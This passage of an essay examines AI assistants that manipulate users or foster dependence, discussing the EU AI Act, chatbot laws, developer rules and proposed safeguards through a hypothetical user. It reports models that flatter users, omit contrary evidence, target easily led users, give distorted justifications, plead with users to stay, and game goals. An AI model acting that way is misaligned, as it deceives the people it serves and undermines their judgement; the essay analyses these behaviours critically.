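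Unlike the uncle, the company invited Ruth to rely on a record of her opinions, presents that record as hers, and can change it without her noticing. These differences don't depend on where her mind ends. The duty to justify disruption is more plausible if it is limited to parties in the company's position. Bye and Kuhlmann direct their argument at institutions, so they could accept this restriction.

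How much justification a disruption needs depends on what the person loses, and the two views describe that loss differently. Clowes and colleagues imagine a company testing an app for people who are losing their memories to Alzheimer's disease. The testers come to depend on it. The company then wants to redesign the app for millions of other people, and can't afford to keep the old version running. If the app is a tool, the benefit to millions may seem enough to justify the change, provided the company helps the testers adapt. If the app is part of the testers' minds, the company would be destroying part of their minds to help others, which many people would forbid whatever the benefit.

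The embedded and extended views are closer than they look, because someone who holds the embedded view can also care about what the testers lose. A woman who can no longer remember her grandchildren's names without the app suffers the same loss wherever we draw the boundary of her mind, and that loss may be grave enough to outweigh a lot of convenience for other people. Someone who accepts the extended view, in turn, may still allow a small infringement for a good reason.

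Bye and Kuhlmann's claim is therefore strongest where a change does serious damage, because the change then needs a strong justification on either view. The claim is weaker where the damage is slight or the change is an improvement. Ruth can then point to little or no harm, and whether the company needed her consent may depend on whether it edited a file about her or a part of her mind.

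## What safeguards have been proposed, and do they work?

If Ruth lives in the European Union, the company that runs her assistant has to obey the EU's AI Act, which bans some kinds of manipulative AI. The Act treats an AI system as something that affects people's decisions. Both sides in the debate about extended minds can accept that description, since it leaves open where minds end. Most other safeguards that lawmakers, companies and researchers have proposed are also acceptable to both sides, for the same reason. They differ in whether they target manipulation or dependence, and in how much evidence supports them.

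### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, a system falls under the ban only if it meets four conditions:

1. Someone puts the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They make people much less able to reach an informed decision, so that people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
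4. The result causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques. The other two kinds entered the text after amendments from the European Parliament, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains.

The reply that praised Ruth and left out the larger study of rent caps could meet the second condition. The European Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include misdirection, in which a system draws attention to some content so that people don't notice other content. The Commission also takes guidance from EU consumer law, under which even accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a way that distorts people's decisions.

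It doesn't matter whether anyone at the company meant to manipulate her. The guidelines point out that a system may learn to manipulate because its training data contain many examples of manipulation, or because manipulation gets better feedback, as happened in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. But the company has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken appropriate steps to prevent significant harm.

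Authorities normally ask how a technique would affect an average member of the group it reaches. With that test, they would miss the model that, in those experiments, manipulated only the 2% of users who were easily led. But where a system tailors its manipulation to individuals, the Commission allows authorities to examine its effects on those individuals.

The Act exempts scientific research, so researchers may study manipulation in a laboratory. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, so a company couldn't rely on it to try out a manipulative version of its product on some of its customers.

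The fourth condition is the hardest to meet in Ruth's case. It requires significant harm, and the main kinds that count are physical, psychological, financial and economic. The Commission suggests considering how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Talking Ruth into a ruinous mortgage might well qualify, but leaving her with a badly supported opinion about rent caps probably doesn't, even if she votes on it.

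The ban can also apply to dependence. The Commission gives the example of a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it and encourages something like addiction, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. The case for banning an app would be weaker if it only left people unable to make up their minds without it, because that harm is less grave. But authorities don't have to wait until harm occurs, and the Commission's guidelines take into account that psychological harm can build up slowly.

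The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) says the guidelines are non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but *EU AI Act Prohibited Practices*, an unofficial guide, still lists both distortion of behaviour and significant harm as requirements.

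The ban may reduce manipulation, since fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover give companies a reason to look for it before they release a product. The guidelines also encourage companies to be open about how a system works, and the Commission thinks visible labels on chatbots reduce the risk of deception. But it concedes in a footnote that deceptive techniques may still affect people significantly despite the labels.

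In the experiments on biased writing assistants, warning people about the bias made no difference to how far their opinions moved, which supports the footnote. A general warning gives a reader little information. If Ruth's app told her it was an AI and might be biased, she still wouldn't know about the second study. A notice that the reply left out a larger study with the opposite result would help her judge the reply, but a system that could produce such a notice could have included the study instead.

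### Large models and companion chatbots

The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots like Ruth's run on. Independent experts wrote it, the Commission published it in July 2025, and companies choose whether to sign. Those that sign agree to assess and reduce certain large-scale risks from their most capable models, including harmful manipulation. The code describes this as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

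The code therefore covers beliefs that nobody has yet acted on, but it is unlikely to apply to a single flattering reply. It might apply if someone used a chatbot to move millions of users towards one side of the debate about rent caps.

Laws on companion chatbots deal mostly with dependence and self-harm. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours after that, that they are not talking to a human. California's law, SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar procedure. Companies must say that a chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and they must remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours to take a break. An early version of the bill would also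 have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people coming back, but legislators removed that provision.

China's internet regulator went further in December 2025, in the draft of its 2026 rules on AI services that imitate human interaction. The draft would bar providers from aiming to replace users' social lives or make users dependent. It would also require them to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use and forbid them from obstructing anyone who wanted to leave a conversation.

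Reminders after two or three hours would probably miss many people who depend on a chatbot. In the four-week study by Fang and colleagues, even the heaviest users averaged less than half an hour a day. A person can depend heavily on an assistant she consults for five minutes before every decision. Reminding people that a chatbot isn't human may not help much either, since those who protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o presumably knew it was a program.

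A rule against obstructing people who want to leave is more promising because it targets a particular design, such as a companion chatbot that pleads with its user to stay. Researchers could test the rule by removing the pleading for a random half of users, then comparing how long the two groups stayed, how they felt and how much they saw of other people.

### What developers promise and what their models do

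OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The February 2025 version prohibited flattering users, and also steering them by concealing relevant facts or emphasising some viewpoints over others. The reply that Ruth read would break both rules. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, so having a rule against flattery was not enough to prevent it.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which sets out the character and values the company wants the model to have. The constitution says that Claude should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses. Its rule of thumb is that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. It allows the kinds of reliance that a person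 would endorse on reflection. For example, someone may be content never to learn to code but unhappy to find that they can no longer form a political opinion.

The rule of thumb helps only if a model can identify how it is influencing someone. A model that distorts its own justifications, as the models trained by Williams and colleagues often did, might readily disclose its reasons while still manipulating people.

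Sharma and colleagues found that Claude sometimes confirmed users' false beliefs. They studied conversations from the month before the new constitution came out, so researchers could use their results as a baseline for later models.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need extra protection. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. To apply the threshold, the company has to measure how far a model can change what people think and do. This is a sensible way to decide when a model needs stronger protection, but a model well below the threshold could still mislead Ruth if she talked to it every evening.

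### Records, notices and the way out

Ruth's most concrete complaint was that the company rewrote her summary without telling her. A version history, like the one in a shared document, would show her what had changed in May and let her restore the old text. Or she could lock the summary so that only she could edit it. She has good reason to want these controls whether they protect her records, as on the embedded view, or part of her mind, as they might on the extended view.

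These safeguards would do much less against persuasion. The chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues tested needed little personal information to persuade people, so Ruth's assistant might still persuade her after she had deleted all the information it had stored about her.

Companies could also tell users when they change the model. A useful notice would include more than a new version number. If the company's tests showed that the new model favoured rent caps more than the old one, Ruth would want to know. A notice does less for people who depend on the old model, because it only gives them time to prepare.

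In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) imagine a busy father, Reko, whose app plans his days, drafts his messages and suggests which tasks to drop. After a while he feels that the app is making his decisions. He would probably regain control if he stopped using it, so they think it is important that people can opt out.

Being allowed to leave may not be enough, though. As Telakivi and colleagues point out, such devices can be addictive, and Reko's own ability to plan may have weakened from lack of use. It also becomes harder to do without a technology once everyone else is expected to have it, as has happened with smartphones. A delete button solves none of these problems, but an app that handed Reko's decisions back a few at a time might help. Reko is fictional and nobody knows whether this would work, but researchers could test it with real users who want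 to cut down.

### Maintainability

Oliveira proposes a safeguard that does presuppose the extended mind thesis. It adds a fourth condition, maintainability, to Clark's three conditions of trust and glue. Someone may have good reason to trust an AI system when she starts using it, but the system can change afterwards. Oliveira therefore requires her to keep checking that it is reliable, trustworthy and accessible. If it no longer is, she must remove it from her thinking. Its makers must build in an off switch before release and ensure that the AI remains subordinate to her.

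The condition is meant to keep people in control of their own decisions, so it addresses both manipulation and dependence. Oliveira worries that an AI system may pursue a goal in a way nobody intended. Oliveira's example is a program that was free to redesign a two-legged robot to get from one point to another, and made it so tall that it could cover the distance by falling over. A system meant to keep Ruth well informed might find a similar shortcut, such as only making her feel well informed.

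Maintainability need not conflict with automatic endorsement, since a person can check her assistant from time to time and trust it in between.

Maintainability is an odd condition, though, for being part of a mind. It would mean that if Otto stopped reviewing his notebook, the address in it would no longer be one of his beliefs, even if the notebook stayed just as accurate. Nobody requires Inga to review her memory for its contents to count as her beliefs. Maintainability makes more sense as advice to anyone who relies on something that can change, and a defender of the embedded view could accept all of that advice.

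One of the paper's reviewers asked what would happen if the AI took over the checking. Oliveira answers that the AI must depend on the human, down to the rules of its algorithm. But this assumes that the human can still judge well. After months of flattery, Ruth may not want to use the off switch, and if she has come to depend on the assistant, she may not be able to manage without it. Oliveira also recommends not coupling our minds with such systems until we understand them better, but this advice comes too late for Ruth, who already uses one.

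Wheeler, by contrast, thinks that in some risky cases we should step back from extended to embedded cognition, as Telakivi and colleagues report. One way to do this would be to design an assistant that remains noticeable, so that people treat what it tells them as advice to consider and not as something they already knew. Ruth's app could, for instance, show her own notes in one colour and newly generated judgments in another. This would make it harder to mistake a new judgment for an old opinion. It might do nothing about flattery, which people enjoy even when they know where it comes from.

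### A limit on how far an AI may move someone

Banning AI systems from changing people's preferences at all would be hopeless. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that people form preferences partly through their dealings with tools, media and one another, so any system that people use a lot will have some influence on them. They want to govern this influence instead. An AI should try to improve a person's well-being, but only in ways that satisfy five constraints:

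- *Inner coherence.* It should not set a person's short-term wants, practical goals, longer commitments and values against one another.
- *Reflective endorsement.* When she looks back, she should not wish that things had gone differently.
- *Bounded influence.* It should not change her preferences too much or too quickly.
- *Epistemic integrity.* It should not increase the factual errors on which her preferences depend.
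- *Empowerment under uncertainty.* The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Bounded influence comes closest to a measurable limit. Let θₜ be the state of Ruth's preferences at time t. We compare what we would expect it to be with the assistant, written π, and under some baseline, written π₀, such as having no assistant:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ] under π, E[θₜ] under π₀)

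Here E is the expected value and d measures distance. Kanwal and Tran then require that the sum of all the distances not exceed a budget, B, and that no single distance exceed δ.

Suppose we measure only Ruth's support for a rent cap, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without an assistant, it would stay at 50 for four weeks. Let B be 40 and δ be 10. One assistant moves her support by 3 points every week. Another moves it by 9 points in the first week and then stops.

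| Assistant | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 30 |
| Sudden | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 36 |

Both assistants stay within the budget. Kanwal and Tran introduce the second limit to control the speed of change, but here it rules out the gradual assistant, which breaks it in week 4, and allows the sudden one, because the formula measures how far Ruth is from the baseline, not how far she has moved since the week before. Measuring the change from week to week would easily fix this.

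Another flaw is harder to fix. The formula compares expected values, so it would give a result of zero influence for an assistant that was equally likely to push Ruth up or down by 20 points.

A limit on changing preferences would also seem to forbid education, since good teachers change what their pupils care about. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this, and mention moral education and public health among the areas where institutions shape preferences on purpose. Part of their answer is to measure change against a suitable baseline. In education, for example, the limit might let an AI tutor change a pupil's preferences about as much as a human tutor would.

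That allows ordinary teaching, but an AI that taught much better than any human might break the limit for that reason. The right baseline for Ruth's politics is even less clear, because her uncle, a newspaper and a professional canvasser would each move her by a different amount. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open. They also accept that "no intervention" is an unsuitable baseline for cases such as addiction, where someone may need help to change.

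We can't separate teaching from manipulation by measuring how much someone's views change, so we have to rely mostly on the other constraints. Of these, epistemic integrity separates the two best. Kanwal and Tran found that mistaken folk theories can shape what students want from their education, and that correcting the mistakes changes those preferences. Epistemic integrity would allow an AI to make corrections like these, but not to leave Ruth more confident than the evidence supports. However, it applies only to factual errors, so it would not stop an assistant from gradually persuading her, without saying anything false, that owners' interests matter more than tenants'.

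Reflective endorsement and inner coherence do cover values, but a system could satisfy both by changing the values that would have led Ruth to object. Kanwal and Tran judge endorsement from the person's state at the end, and after ten evenings of praise Ruth might be delighted with how things went. If her liking for a candidate conflicts with one of her convictions, the assistant could restore inner coherence by weakening the conviction. Kanwal and Tran would rather it revised the less important preference, but their formula measures only how much the layers disagree.

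The proposal is a sketch, and nobody has yet shown that it reduces manipulation. To enforce the limit, a company would have to estimate what Ruth values and what she would have valued without its product. Randomised experiments can estimate the latter for groups of users, but not for one person. A company that could forecast how her values respond to different kinds of influence could also use the forecast to manipulate her, so someone else would have to supervise its use.

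The formalism keeps the person's preferences separate from what the AI does, which suits the embedded view. A defender of the extended mind could adapt it by treating part of θₜ as stored in the AI. Editing Ruth's stored ranking of budget proposals would then count against the limit even if she never looked at it.

### Thinking before asking

Other designs make people do some of the thinking before they see the AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several of these with 199 people who made decisions about nutrition with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people had to make their own decision first, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only if they asked. These groups accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes than people who saw its advice and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked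 best.

Rent caps are a harder subject than nutrition, where questions have right answers. Stating an opinion first might not protect Ruth, since participants in the persuasion experiments rated their agreement with a policy before they talked to a chatbot, and the chatbots still changed their views. But choosing a number on a scale takes little thought, and writing down reasons might work better. It would at least leave her with a record of what she used to think, which people tend to misremember.

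People who depend on an AI system to answer one question after another may come to feel that they know more than they do. *Doom Researching* predicts that they will overestimate their knowledge less if they have to explain things in their own words, check sources, keep to a time limit and produce something at the end. It suggests an experiment comparing people who use AI with these requirements, people who use it without them, and people who don't use it.

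Before saving the summary in March, Ruth's assistant could have asked her to explain why a rent cap would mean fewer new flats. If the prediction is right, she might then have remembered more in June than just her conclusion. This would help her stay able to argue for her views, but it would not protect her from one-sided evidence, because she would only have learned to explain the evidence she had seen.

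A company that adds friction might lose customers to one that doesn't, since users gave higher-than-average approval to the potentially disempowering conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied. A legal requirement would remove this disadvantage, but it would also impose interruptions on people who don't need them. Ruth could instead tell the assistant in advance, when she is calm, to ask for her own view before it answers political questions. This respects her wishes, but the people who most need such a setting may be the least likely to turn it on.

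In *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, Clark also calls on users to practise cognitive hygiene, which means developing good habits about what to entrust to an AI system, when to believe it and when to check. Clark thinks AI can become part of a person's mind, so for him this is partly a matter of looking after oneself, but someone who thinks of AI as a tool has just as much reason to use it carefully.

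There is little evidence yet on whether such habits protect people. In *Human-Centered AI Metacognition*, Lu, Chen and Wei (2026) developed a Chinese-language questionnaire to measure the similar habits of recognising what AI can and can't do, monitoring what it says, and regulating how far it takes part in one's thinking. People with higher scores were more likely to report using AI to support their thinking while staying actively involved. But the study relied on self-reports and did not test whether high scorers were harder to mislead. Most people who used a biased writing assistant failed to notice its bias, so a person's confidence in her own vigilance may be a poor guide to how vigilant she is.

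Some habits are easy to try. Ruth could ask her assistant for the best evidence against her view, which might have brought up the larger study. She could also ring her uncle or put the same question to another AI system, although *Doom Researching* warns that people may switch between systems for reassurance and not to verify anything.

Ruth could also take a break from her assistant. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study in which people gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections. They followed the news less, but became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. The result may not apply to chatbots, since people who gave up an assistant might lose useful information without becoming any happier. Still, a month without hers would show Ruth which of her opinions she could explain unaided and which decisions she could not make alone.
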